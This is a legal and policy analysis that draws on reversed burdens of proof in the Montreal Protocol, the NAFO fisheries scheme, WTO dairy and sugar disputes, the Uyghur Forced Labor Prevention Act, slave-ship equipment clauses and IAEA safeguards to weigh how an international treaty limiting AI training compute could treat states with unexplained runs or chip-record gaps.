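A party to the Montreal Protocol can report production above its limit without releasing anything. The treaty subtracts chemicals that a party destroys or uses as feedstock to make other products. If a factory makes a batch in December and destroys it in January, the production counts in the first year and the destruction in the second, so the first year's figure may be above the limit.

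The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/17* (2006) lists four such explanations that governments had given. Three concerned production that a party had stockpiled for later destruction, feedstock use, or export to meet developing countries' basic needs. The fourth concerned imports stockpiled for feedstock use, which the Implementation Committee had already found consistent with the treaty. For the other three, the parties asked the Secretariat to keep a record of cases and agreed to revisit the question later.

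By 2010 the record contained 29 cases since 1999, involving 12 parties. The treaty's parties then adopted a general rule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/20*. A party must identify the excess and its purpose when it reports its data. If it also states that its own rules prevent any other use of the chemicals, the Committee considers "no follow-up action" necessary.

Under the rule, the Committee doesn't have to hear the same explanation every year, and governments know beforehand what they have to show. The rule is also generous, because a party only has to report that it has the measures, and no one has to inspect the warehouse. That may be reasonable for a few tonnes of solvent, which will still be in its tanks if someone checks later. If a compute treaty accepted the equivalent statement about 5,000 chips, the other parties would be trusting a government on the point in dispute.

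### Vessels sighted in a regulated area

Fisheries bodies use presumptions against vessels registered in countries that have not joined those bodies. For example, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing on the high seas off Canada and Greenland. Its members accept quotas, but an owner can avoid these by registering a ship in a non-member country. NAFO cannot accuse such a ship of breaking quota rules that its flag state never accepted.

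NAFO's members worked around this in the *Scheme to Promote Compliance by Non-Contracting Party Vessels* (1997). A non-member's vessel sighted fishing in the regulated area "is presumed to be undermining the effectiveness" of NAFO's conservation measures. The presumption extends to any other non-member's vessel that has transferred fish to or from the sighted one, wherever the transfer took place. "Fishing activities" include processing fish and preparing to fish, so the presumption covers even a vessel whose crew is only readying its nets.

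The member that sighted the vessel tries to inform it, and the NAFO Secretariat passes the report to all members within one business day and to the flag state as soon as possible. When the vessel enters a member's port, officials must inspect its documents, logbooks, gear and catch before it lands anything. If they find any of nine species, including Atlantic cod and Greenland halibut, the vessel may not land any of its fish "unless the vessel establishes" that those species came from outside the regulated area. For a second list of species, including haddock, the vessel can instead establish that it followed NAFO's rules.

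A captain carrying cod therefore has to prove where it was caught, rather than officials having to prove that it came from NAFO waters. This is fair in terms of access to evidence, because the captain has the logbook and the officials have only a sighting. However, the scheme sets no standard of proof and leaves the decision to the port's own officials. Members must report the evidence that vessels presented whenever they allow a landing, which would help other members notice if a port's officials were too easily persuaded.

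The proof about the catch lifts only the ban on landing. Members' own vessels may not take fish from a sighted ship even with that proof, and the scheme has no procedure for rebutting the presumption that the ship was undermining conservation. An owner could still argue that the sighting misidentified the ship. The presumption is written without an exception, much like the MIRI draft's assumption about the aim of an unauthorised training run, but it leads to a ban on selling fish, whereas the MIRI draft's assumption could help to justify an attack.

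NAFO also wrote to flag states, with mixed results, though the port ban did not depend on their replies. NAFO (2003) reports that Cyprus had not answered a letter and that the EU was still waiting for replies to letters it had sent to Belize and the Dominican Republic. The following year, members drafted a letter asking Dominica to investigate its vessels and report any action against them, and the EU suggested handing it to Dominica's representatives in Brussels as a formal diplomatic protest (NAFO, 2004).

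In 2005 NAFO widened the trigger to include vessels that a member had identified "by other means" than a sighting, which could cover satellite data or trade documents. It also separated suspicion from guilt more clearly by placing vessels reported for fishing in the area on a provisional list and moving them to a second list only if its General Council finds that they engaged in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. Other fisheries bodies, including the one for Antarctic waters, have adopted similar presumptions.

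### What carries over to compute data

The Montreal and NAFO presumptions can be set beside the nearest equivalent in a compute treaty:

| | Montreal Protocol (Iran) | NAFO scheme of 1997 | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reported consumption above the limit | Non-member's vessel sighted fishing in the area | Declared run above the limit, or a large gap in chip records |
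| Presumed fact | Non-compliance in that year | The vessel is undermining conservation measures | The chips carried out a prohibited run |
| What answers it | An explanation that the parties accept, such as laboratory use | For the landing ban, proof of where the fish came from or, for some species, that the vessel followed the rules | Records of what the chips were doing |
| Result without an answer | Requests, warnings, and possibly a halt to supplies | No landing in members' ports | For the drafters to decide |

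The Montreal procedure is a good model for the first weeks of a compute dispute. When a reported figure exceeds the limit, the state receives a provisional finding, a deadline for its explanation and a request for a plan, but it keeps its standing in the treaty. Drafters could also copy the list of recognised explanations, each with a stated condition, though the conditions would need to require more than a government's word.

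Its handling of confidential data would be useful too. In 2025 Somalia asked the parties to revise its baseline figures without supplying enough support. The Implementation Committee pointed out that Somalia could give the missing information, if confidential, to the Secretariat, which would treat it with professional secrecy. Under an AI treaty, a state could similarly show its training logs to a small technical staff, and other governments would see only the staff's conclusion. Governments would trust such a staff less with the design of an AI model than with figures on solvent imports, so the treaty would need tighter rules on who can join the staff.

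An AI treaty could also copy NAFO's two lists. A monitoring alarm could put a cluster on a provisional list, with extra inspections, but only a decision by the treaty body would establish a breach. The treaty could follow the same scheme in dealing with states that do not join. Members could not hold a non-member to a limit on training compute, but they could presume that its large unexplained clusters were undermining the treaty and refuse to sell it chips. Fishing vessel owners who gave in to such pressure did so because they needed somewhere to land their catch. An AI company can deliver its product over the internet, so members would have to apply the pressure through the chips it buys.

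The presumptions fit chip data less well in one respect, because a gap in chip records is much weaker evidence of the presumed fact than the environmental and fisheries triggers are. Consumption above the limit is itself prohibited unless an exemption applies, and a ship hauling nets in NAFO waters without a quota is almost certainly undermining the quota system. A gap in chip records is more like the loss of a fishing boat's tracking signal in an ocean where most fishing is legal.

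Environmental cases involve physical evidence that lasts longer than evidence of computation. Officials can weigh a stockpile or open a ship's hold after the accusation. They can also check a country's reported chemical imports against the exporter's records, and the same method would work for chip sales. It would not work for computation inside one data centre, because no second party keeps independent records. Once the computation ends, only the operator's logs and whatever the monitors recorded remain. If both are faulty, an honest state has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

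The Montreal procedure would also be too slow. Iran exceeded its limit in 2005, and the parties presumed non-compliance in late 2006 and closed the question in 2007. That pace was tolerable because two extra ODP-tonnes do very little damage, and lower consumption in later years can make up for them. A large cluster could finish a prohibited run in days, and the developer could copy the resulting model long before the annual figures were due.

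## Reversed burdens in trade law

Trade judges have decided contested cases in which exceeding a numerical limit reversed the burden of proof, though trade disputes can last longer than Iran's case did. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements limit governments' tariffs, subsidies and other measures that distort trade. When one member accuses another of breaking an agreement, a panel hears the case. Until December 2019, the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, which then had too few members to hear appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments.

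### Wool shirts and the ordinary rule

In the 1990s the United States restricted imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India. It relied on a clause in a textile agreement that allowed temporary restrictions under certain conditions. India argued that the United States had to prove it met those conditions because the clause was an exception to the general rules.

In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), the Appellate Body held that India first had to make a *prima facie* case by presenting enough evidence to raise a presumption that the United States had broken a WTO agreement. The United States then had to rebut the presumption or lose. The Appellate Body found it hard to see how courts could work if merely asserting a claim might amount to proof. India had already won before the panel, so the ruling on the burden did not change the result.

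The Appellate Body accepted that a member relying on a true exception has to prove it. Its example was the general exceptions in the main trade agreement, which it compared to a defence in an ordinary lawsuit. The textile clause was different because it was part of a carefully negotiated balance of rights and obligations. Wording a compute treaty's permission for specialised models as an exception might therefore not be enough to put the burden on the accused state, so the drafters would need to specify who has to prove what.

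"Presumption" has a looser meaning in *Wool Shirts* than in a compute treaty. No rule specifies the trigger, and the amount of evidence needed varies from case to case, so a panel must weigh the complainant's evidence to decide whether a presumption has arisen. Barceló (2008), in *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement*, calls the Appellate Body's terms "disturbingly ambiguous" for both common and civil lawyers, and worries that a future panel might demand far too much proof from a complainant. Governments avoid some of that uncertainty by setting a numerical trigger, as they did for farm exports.

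### Exports above a promised quantity

The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture let members keep subsidising farm exports up to the quantities listed in their schedules. Exporting more than that was a breach only if the member subsidised the excess. Similarly, under a treaty that bans general-purpose models but allows specialised ones, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a breach only if the model is general-purpose.

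Under Article 10.3 of the WTO Agreement on Agriculture, a member that claims it has not subsidised exports above its limit "must establish that no export subsidy" supported them. Among existing treaty rules, this is the closest match to a presumption triggered by training compute. Both rules apply to quantities that can be lawful, and require the state to show that the excess was lawful.

The Appellate Body first interpreted the article in the WTO's *Canada* (2002), its third ruling in a dispute that New Zealand and the United States had brought over Canadian dairy exports. Everybody agreed that Article 10.3 changed the burden of proof, but they disagreed about how far. The difference shows up when the evidence about a subsidy is evenly balanced:

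| Reading of Article 10.3 | What the complainant must do | What the exporting state must do | Who loses if the evidence on the subsidy is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | Prove the excess and make a *prima facie* case of subsidy | Prove that there was no subsidy | Exporting state, if the complainant made its *prima facie* case |
| Canada | Prove the excess, then rebut the state's evidence | Produce enough evidence to raise a presumption of no subsidy | Complainant |
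| The Appellate Body | Prove the excess | Prove that there was no subsidy | Exporting state |

The Appellate Body rejected both the panel's reading and Canada's, which would have shifted little more than the burden of production. Once the complainant has proved that exports exceeded the limit, the exporting state bears "the consequences of any doubts" about the subsidy, and the complainant might win without presenting any evidence on that point. The Appellate Body reasoned that the rule gives governments an incentive to make sure they can show they are keeping to their limits. In a compute treaty, the same incentive would lead developers to keep their training logs.

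### Canada's export milk

Canadian government agencies set the domestic price of milk and give each farmer a quota, which limits how much milk the farmer can sell at home. In 1999 Canada lost the first round of the case because it had been supplying processors with discounted milk to make into exports. It then created a category called commercial export milk, which farmers could sell to processors in any quantity and at any price the two agreed on. Since no official took part in these sales, Canada said it no longer subsidised the exports.

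The complainants replied that cheap milk was a form of payment. In 2000 the average farmer spent 57.27 Canadian dollars to produce 100 litres of milk and sold the same amount for export at about 29 dollars. Farmers could afford this because the domestic price, which the government kept high, already covered most of their fixed costs. The export price only had to be a little more than the added cost of feeding the cows and running the equipment for longer.

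Canada contested the calculation, arguing that the judges should look at each farmer's own costs and count only cash, leaving out the family's unpaid work, the owner's capital and the expense of selling the milk. Its evidence didn't quite fit this argument, because it gave averages for ten groups of farmers rather than figures for each farmer. The panel found that Canada had failed to prove its case even by its own method. On appeal, the judges held that the right figure was an industry-wide average including all those costs, because the obligation belonged to Canada as a country. They noted that Canada had not proposed any other way to value the family's labour.

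The burden of proof mattered more in deciding where farmers got the money to sell below cost. The panel had concluded only that a significant percentage of them were "likely" to be using their domestic earnings. The WTO's appellate judges thought the likelihood fairly high, and added that in any event Canada had to prove the absence of a subsidy. Canada pointed to about 100 farmers who sold no milk at home and so could not have been using domestic earnings. This was not enough, because about 8,000 farmers sold export milk and Canada could be in breach even if a few of them received no subsidy. A government accused over a large block of unaccounted-for compute might likewise fail to meet its burden if it could explain only some of the chips.

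The dispute took nearly five years even though the burden was reversed. The first panel began work in March 1998 and members adopted the final ruling in January 2003, according to the WTO's *Canada* (2021), a summary of the three rounds. Much of the delay came in 2001, when the Appellate Body decided that the panel should have compared the export price with the cost of production. The panel had made no findings about costs and the Appellate Body could not make them itself, so the complainants had to begin again.

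A tribunal can't apply a burden-of-proof rule until it knows which fact has to be proved. If the judges in a compute case decided halfway through that "general-purpose" depends on a model's behaviour and not on its training data, both sides would need new evidence, and the developer might no longer have the model. The treaty parties therefore need to agree on the annex that defines the permitted kinds of model before the first dispute.

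### Europe's surplus sugar

The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, was allowed to subsidise exports of 1,273,500 tonnes of sugar a year. In the 2000/2001 season it exported 4,097,000 tonnes, more than three times that limit. Australia, Brazil and Thailand complained, and won the appeal in *European Communities – Export Subsidies on Sugar* (2005).

Europe argued in part that a footnote in its schedule let it subsidise up to 1.6 million additional tonnes of sugar, matching its imports from India and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The judges gave the footnote no legal effect. Even if they had accepted it in full, the remaining exports of about 2.5 million tonnes would have been nearly double the limit.

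The rest of the defence concerned "C sugar", the sugar that European factories produced above their domestic quotas. They had to export it, except for a limited amount they could carry over to the next year. Europe paid export refunds on quota sugar but not on C sugar, so it denied subsidising C sugar. The judges applied the reasoning from the dairy case. High domestic prices covered the factories' fixed costs, which let them sell C sugar abroad at a profit for much less than the average cost of making it. Europe objected that C sugar was cheaper to make because factories paid less for the beet. The judges answered that all the sugar came from one line of production and differed only in its label.

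Europe also tried to narrow the reversed burden. It argued that who must prove a claim is a separate issue from who must state it, so the complainants should have identified each alleged subsidy at the start. The judges found this complaint specific enough. The distinction is still useful for a compute treaty, because a state can fairly be asked to explain a particular training run or gap in the chip records, but it can't prepare an answer to an accusation that its computing is suspicious in general.

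These cases are a weaker test of a reversed burden than they appear. In both, the complainants brought evidence of subsidy, although the rule didn't oblige them to, and the panels found that evidence enough for a *prima facie* case. Canada and Europe lost mainly because the judges took a broad view of what counts as a subsidy. Neither ruling shows how judges would treat a complainant that proved the excess but offered no evidence of subsidy. The cases do show that governments will accept a numerical trigger, that judges can apply it, and that the definition of the presumed fact may affect the outcome more than the burden of proof does.

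### The five per cent rule that expired

WTO members also tried a presumption about the effects of subsidies in general. Under the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, a member may object to a subsidy that causes "serious prejudice" to its interests, for instance by taking sales from its exporters. Such effects are hard to prove, because prices and market shares change for many reasons. Article 6.1 therefore deemed serious prejudice to exist if a subsidy exceeded 5 per cent of a product's value or took certain especially suspect forms, such as forgiving a company's debts to the government.

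An annex explained the calculation:

rate of subsidy = cost to the government ÷ value of the company's sales in the previous 12 months

If a government gave 12 million euros to a company with sales of 200 million, the subsidy rate was 6 per cent and the presumption applied. Separate subsidies to the same company counted together, so a government could not stay under the threshold by splitting them among several ministries. For a company in its first year, which would have few or no sales, the threshold was 15 per cent of the funds invested.

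The number was less precise than it looks. Suppose the same company received 40 million euros towards a factory that would run for 20 years. The subsidy would be 20 per cent of sales if counted all at once, but 1 per cent a year if spread over the life of the factory. A footnote left members to settle later any matters the annex did not specify. Rules for counting training compute could leave similar gaps, such as whether a developer must include failed runs, or the operations another model used to generate the training data.

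The subsidising government could rebut the presumption under Article 6.2 by demonstrating that the subsidy had caused none of four listed effects: displacing imports in the government's own market, displacing another member's exports elsewhere, pushing down prices or taking sales to a significant degree, and steadily raising the government's share of the world market in a commodity. Disproving all four was demanding, but the government knew what it had to disprove. The complainant's initial burden was light, because when it requested consultations it could limit its evidence to whether the subsidy met the conditions in Article 6.1.

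Article 31 applied the presumption for only five years from 1995, together with two articles that protected certain subsidies for research, poor regions and environmental improvements from challenge. A committee of all the members had to review these provisions before the end of 1999 and could extend them only by consensus, which it did not reach. Some developing countries thought that the protected categories suited richer members, and governments had little time left to agree after the WTO's ministerial meeting in Seattle collapsed that December. They let the presumption and the protections lapse, and never found that the presumption had produced wrong results.

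The presumption of serious prejudice had also been little tested before it lapsed. The agreement exempted developing countries from it, so when the European Communities and the United States challenged Indonesia's aid to a national car programme in the late 1990s, they had to prove serious prejudice with positive evidence. Only the European Communities succeeded. After the presumption lapsed, Brazil had to show with economic evidence that American cotton subsidies had held down the world price. It won in 2005, but poorer cotton exporters could hardly have afforded such a case. In 2020 the United States, the EU and Japan proposed reversing the burden again for very large subsidies and some other harmful ones, which suggests that governments still thought a reversed burden was useful.

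Drafters of a compute treaty can learn most from the expiry date. A trial period can make an untested presumption easier to accept, and it forces a review when algorithms have changed. But if renewal needs consensus, any member can end the presumption by refusing to agree, perhaps to win a concession on an unrelated issue. A treaty could instead keep the presumption in force unless the members vote to change it.

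### Presumed harm, hidden processes and withheld papers

Under Article 3.8 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, a panel that has found a breach presumes that the breach harmed the complainant, and the losing member has to show otherwise. In the sugar dispute, Brazil and Thailand put their losses for 2002 at 494 million and 151 million US dollars. Europe did not contest the amounts but argued that the complainants had never expected it to cut exports of C sugar, so they had lost nothing they were entitled to. The WTO's appellate judges held that this argument did not rebut the presumption unless Europe showed that its subsidies had caused no adverse trade effects.

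That leaves a narrow way to rebut the presumption. In *US – Superfund* (1987), decided under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, the United States had taxed imported oil 3.5 cents a barrel more than domestic oil, and argued that so small a difference had little or no effect on trade. The panel ruled against it and remarked that no government had ever succeeded in rebutting the presumption of harm. A formally rebuttable presumption can thus go unrebutted for decades. This one does limited damage because it applies only after somebody has proved the breach.

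A rule on patents comes closer to the problem of hidden computation. Suppose a company holds a patent on a way of making a drug, and a rival sells the identical drug. The owner can't tell from the tablets how the rival made them, and can't walk into the factory to check. Article 34 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let courts order the rival to prove that it used a different process. Members must also presume that the rival used the patented process, in at least one of two situations: when the product is new, or when the rival probably used that process and the owner has made reasonable efforts to find out but failed.

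The second situation would suit a compute treaty because the accuser must try to investigate before the burden shifts. The treaty could require a state to show that it had asked for clarification and used the inspections available to it before relying on the presumption. Article 34 also requires courts to respect the rival's legitimate interest in protecting its manufacturing secrets when it presents its proof. A laboratory explaining a training run would need the same protection.

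If a treaty has no presumption, an accuser can still ask the tribunal for an adverse inference, but trade panels have been nearly as reluctant as the International Court of Justice to draw one. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil alleged that a Canadian state agency had subsidised sales of regional jets. When the panel asked for details of one financing deal, Canada refused, saying the procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. The Appellate Body held that members have a duty to answer such requests, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal. It described such an inference as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not a punishment.

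Even so, the panel had chosen not to draw the inference, and the Appellate Body let that stand, though it said it might well have decided differently. Canada still won on that transaction despite breaking its duty to cooperate. Panels have occasionally been more willing to infer facts that the complainant would otherwise have had to prove, as in a later case that the United States brought over rice imports, where Turkey repeatedly failed to answer the panel's questions. An accuser in a compute dispute could not be sure that its panel would follow the rice case rather than Brazil's.

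### Goods from Xinjiang

The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, created a strict presumption that officials apply every day. American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officers used to need evidence about particular goods or producers. Under the 2022 law, they presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, is the product of forced labour and cannot enter the country. The law sets no minimum amount, so it can cover a solar panel assembled in Malaysia that contains a little silicon from Xinjiang.

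To get an exception, an importer must have followed the government's guidance on checking its suppliers, answered every question from customs completely, and shown by clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour went into the goods. Customs must report each exception to Congress and publish the report.

By the summer of 2025, US customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion under the law. It had refused entry to many, released several thousand, and reported no exceptions.

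Most importers who got their goods back did so by tracing the materials and showing that none came from Xinjiang or from a listed company. Customs then decided that the law did not apply, and it released thousands of shipments on that basis. No shipment was released by rebutting the presumption, which would have required the importer to accept the link with Xinjiang and prove that the workers there were free.

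The lack of exceptions does not prove the standard is impossible to meet. Few importers may have seriously tried, because tracing cotton to a farm in Texas is easier than investigating a factory in Xinjiang, and an importer with a doubtful supplier can find another one. But those who did try would have had trouble finding evidence that customs would believe. Several auditing firms stopped inspecting labour conditions in Xinjiang in 2020 because they could not work there freely, and a worker who is being coerced can't safely say so to a visitor. The law's supporters would say the presumption exists for this reason, and that goods should be kept out if nobody can check the factory that made them.

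The model clause for declared compute sets the same standard for a state that hid a training run above the limit. The American experience suggests that in such cases the presumption may be nearly conclusive in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because an importer depends on records in somebody else's factory, while a state can order its own laboratories to produce theirs. But a state that has lost its logs, or whose rivals refuse to trust those logs, would be in much the same position as the importer. Drafters who choose the higher standard should expect hardly any state to meet it.

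They should also count each way that states clear themselves separately. If a treaty body reported only that it had dropped 90 of 100 cases, governments might conclude that the presumption was easy to rebut. Yet all 90 could have been mistakes about the number of chips or the size of a run. Someone planning a large but permitted run would want to know how often states that admitted the size of their run succeeded in proving it was harmless.

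### What makes a numerical trigger workable

Farm exports suit a numerical trigger partly because other countries' import records can confirm the tonnage, as they can for chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Subsidy rates are harder to establish because the cost may be spread across several budgets, so the annex to the subsidies agreement had to supply a method for calculating them. Training compute is more like a subsidy rate than export tonnage, because outsiders can only estimate it. A compute limit can still serve as a trigger, but the treaty needs an agreed estimation method and a margin of error around the limit.

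It also helps that the exporting states had written the dairy and sugar limits into their own schedules. Canada knew its limit in advance and could have stayed below it if it doubted that it could prove exports above the limit were unsubsidised. An AI developer has a similar choice only if it can do useful work below the limit. A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would require many ordinary developers to prove their case.

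Reversed burdens also differ in how easily the accused can get evidence for a rebuttal. Canada could gather farm accounts for the judges to read, though the accounts did not help in the end. An importer often cannot get the evidence it needs from Xinjiang. A compute trigger will be fair to the extent that the accused can answer it with records that an honest developer would have kept anyway and can show without revealing its secrets.

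Rough presumptions are tolerable in trade law because the consequences of losing a case are relatively mild. After the dairy ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body recommended only that Canada bring its measures into line with the agreement. Members do not normally have to pay for past breaches. If the loser does nothing, the winner may retaliate with trade measures, and in serious prejudice cases the WTO authorises measures under the subsidies agreement that are "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects". The Xinjiang law is harsher, but importers can usually send goods stopped by customs to another country. When one of these presumptions leads to a wrong result, somebody loses money, and the government can correct the mistake for next year's exports.

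The response to a breach of a compute treaty may have to be faster and harder to undo than a trade remedy. If a state has trained a prohibited model, ordering it to comply in future lets it keep the model. The other parties may want it to delete the model and shut down the cluster, and if it refuses they may turn to sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, to force. If the model turns out to have been permitted, no later ruling can fully repair the damage. The record of Article 10.3 is therefore good support for making a state explain a run above the limit and stop the disputed work while it does, but much weaker support for imposing a security sanction merely because the explanation left the judges in doubt.

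## Presumptions in slave-ship treaties, nuclear safeguards and the Iraq inspections

Losing a trade dispute costs a government money, but other treaties have attached heavier consequences to suspicious equipment or missing records. Under nineteenth-century slave-ship treaties, naval officers could seize a merchant ship for carrying too many water casks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify what became of the state's uranium or plutonium. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after Iraq failed to show what had happened to its old chemical and biological weapons.

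### Suspicious fittings on merchant ships

In 1817 Britain made treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands that let their navies search each other's merchant ships for slaves. At first a captain could seize a ship only if he found slaves on board, so crews put their captives ashore when a warship approached. In 1823 Portugal agreed that a navy could also seize a ship on "clear and undeniable proof" that it had carried slaves earlier in the voyage, according to *The Brazilian Debut*, part of a legal history of Brazil's slave-trade treaty with Britain. Navies still could not seize a ship that was waiting off the African coast to load slaves, even if it had a slave deck ready and shackles in the hold.

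Britain's solution was the equipment clause, which made a ship's fittings evidence against it. The Netherlands accepted one early. According to *The treaty of 1835* (2009), George Canning, the British foreign secretary, proposed that Spain follow the Dutch example. Spain agreed in June 1835, and Article X of its new treaty listed fittings that counted as *prima facie* evidence of slave trading. A later treaty with Portugal, printed in The Gazette, and the *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* of April 1862 also had equipment clauses.

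Article VI of the American treaty lists ten things that an ordinary merchant ship should not need: hatches with open gratings, extra partitions, spare planks for laying a second deck, shackles or handcuffs, more water than the crew would use, an extraordinary number of casks, too many mess tubs, an oversized boiler or more than one ordinary boiler, far more food than the crew could eat, and too many mats.

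Some of these had innocent uses, and the treaty allowed for them. Palm-oil traders, for example, needed a lot of empty casks. A captain could carry them if he had a certificate from the customs house at his port of departure that the owner had given security that the casks would hold only palm oil or other lawful goods. Extra food and mats did not count if the ship's manifest listed them as cargo, but the treaty made no such exception for shackles.

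If the captor proved that any one of the ten had been on board during the voyage, the court had to condemn the ship unless its master or owners produced "clear and incontrovertible evidence" that the ship was on lawful business when the navy stopped it and that every listed item on board was indispensable to that business. A trader with a genuine cargo of cloth would still lose if he couldn't explain a second boiler. The American treaty required the owner to supply the kind of undeniable proof that the 1823 rule for Portuguese ships had required of the navy.

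A mixed court heard the case. Each country appointed a judge and an arbitrator, and if the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. The court had to rule within 20 days if practicable, and nobody could appeal. If the court condemned the ship, the authorities broke it up and sold the pieces, unless one of the two governments bought it for its navy. The owners also faced punishment at home unless they proved that they had taken no part in the enterprise.

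An owner who won in court could normally claim for losses. The daily allowance for a 200-ton ship was £10, so two months' detention would earn about £600, plus compensation for any damage to the cargo. But Article VII denied all compensation if any of the ten items had been on board, even when the court released the ship. Similarly, Britain's *Slave Trade Act, 1873* (Irish Statute Book) treated a ship with listed equipment as a slaver "unless the contrary be proved". That standard was much easier to meet, but an owner who met it still got no damages.

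The case for denying compensation is that officers who risked paying for every honest mistake might have stopped searching. But the rule also removed a reason to be careful, and a share of the prize money already gave British officers a reason to seize ships.

### Convictions and false seizures

The Anglo-American courts never heard a case, because the transatlantic slave trade collapsed soon after the treaty, so nobody knows how their judges would have applied the standard. The older mixed courts condemned 567 ships and released 56, a conviction rate of 91 per cent, according to the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database. At least 225 of the condemned ships had no slaves on board.

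The conviction rate is a poor guide to accuracy. Many of the ships were carrying captives, which left little to argue about, and the British often judged cases alone. *The Brazilian Debut* cites figures for the British-Brazilian court in Sierra Leone, where disease made it hard to keep judges. British members decided 81 of its 109 cases without a Brazilian present. In 10 of the other 28, the two judges disagreed, and each time the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country.

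The same court also applied an equipment rule that Brazil had not accepted. Brazilian and British diplomats signed an equipment clause in 1835, but Brazil never ratified it. In 1839 the British judge, sitting without a Brazilian colleague, condemned the *Empreendedor* for its equipment alone. By 1843 the court had condemned about 40 Brazilian ships on that principle, although John Dodson, a legal adviser to the British government, thought the treaty did not justify it. When a Brazilian judge was present, the result could depend on which arbitrator was drawn by lot. In 1842 the court condemned the *Galianna* and released the *Ermelinda*, which had similar equipment. Brazil complained and claimed compensation, but Britain replied that the court's decisions could not be appealed.

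Many of these ships were probably slavers. British commissioners reported that two of them, the *Confidencia* and the *Esperança*, had slave decks, gratings, boilers and provisions, "a complete equipment for the Slave Trade". The court may therefore have been wrong about the law more often than about the facts. No one knows how many innocent ships it condemned, because no higher court ever reviewed the evidence.

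The equipment clause seems to have reduced the trade. Commander Henry Matson, who had served off West Africa, told Parliament that slaving there fell a great deal after Spain accepted the clause. But traders tried to evade it, for example by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to it. The *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'* describes a brig that had American colours and papers but that the British-Spanish court condemned in 1840 as Spanish. Traders could also hide the listed equipment. An American court report, *The Malaga. Lovett et al. v. Bispham*, quotes naval instructions from 1844 warning that slavers took care to "put on the appearance of honest traders". A published list of suspicious items is most useful against offenders who haven't yet adapted to it.

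### Plutonium that doesn't add up

Nuclear inspectors look for gaps in quantities. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, under agreements based on a standard text from 1972 called INFCIRC/153. At a plant that handles material as powder or liquid, inspectors periodically calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

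With perfect measurements and no diversion, the answer would be zero. In practice, some plutonium sticks to the pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. The answer can be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

The problem is worst at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. If 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium, 8,000 kg passes through each year, and a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kg. That is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb.

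Suppose 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, and inspectors set an alarm that an honest plant would trigger in only 5 per cent of years. The alarm level would be 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If somebody removed 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 to about 6 per cent. To give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing, the thief would have to take

2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

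which is enough for more than 30 bombs.

More frequent checks can reduce the total error. About 667 kg passes through the plant each month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error over a year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument gives the same error every month, and twelve equal errors add up to 80 kg again. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a tank even when the inspectors cannot measure its contents exactly.

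Large gaps can have innocent causes. In 2003 Japan disclosed that an older plant at Tokai had accumulated a plutonium shortfall of 206 kg since 1977, about 3 per cent of what it had separated. After a review, Japan attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates, and reduced the figure to 59 kg. Under a rule that presumed diversion from the original figure, Japan would have been accused of taking enough plutonium for 25 bombs.

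### Paragraph 19, North Korea and Iran

INFCIRC/153 has no such presumption. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors may act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It can report the state to the Security Council and cut off technical help, among other measures. In deciding what to do, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

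Paragraph 19 makes the state bear some of the consequences of doubt without presuming that it diverted anything. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for presuming that refusal indicates a violation, but paragraph 19 contains no such presumption. The Board's finding concerns what inspectors could not establish, and the Board doesn't have to act.

The Board used the paragraph against North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when it was separated, and inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. Satellite images also showed what looked like hidden waste stores. The agency asked to inspect two sites, which North Korea called military and refused to open. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had not complied with its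 agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, so the suspicion was well founded. But the case is weak support for drawing conclusions from a gap alone, because the Board had a declaration that the samples contradicted, and North Korea then refused inspections that might have explained the difference. Outsiders still don't know exactly how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992.

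In Iran, inspectors investigated traces of processed uranium at sites the government had never declared, and its explanations did not satisfy them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also concluded that, because of these failures, the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The resolution did not immediately refer the matter to the Security Council.

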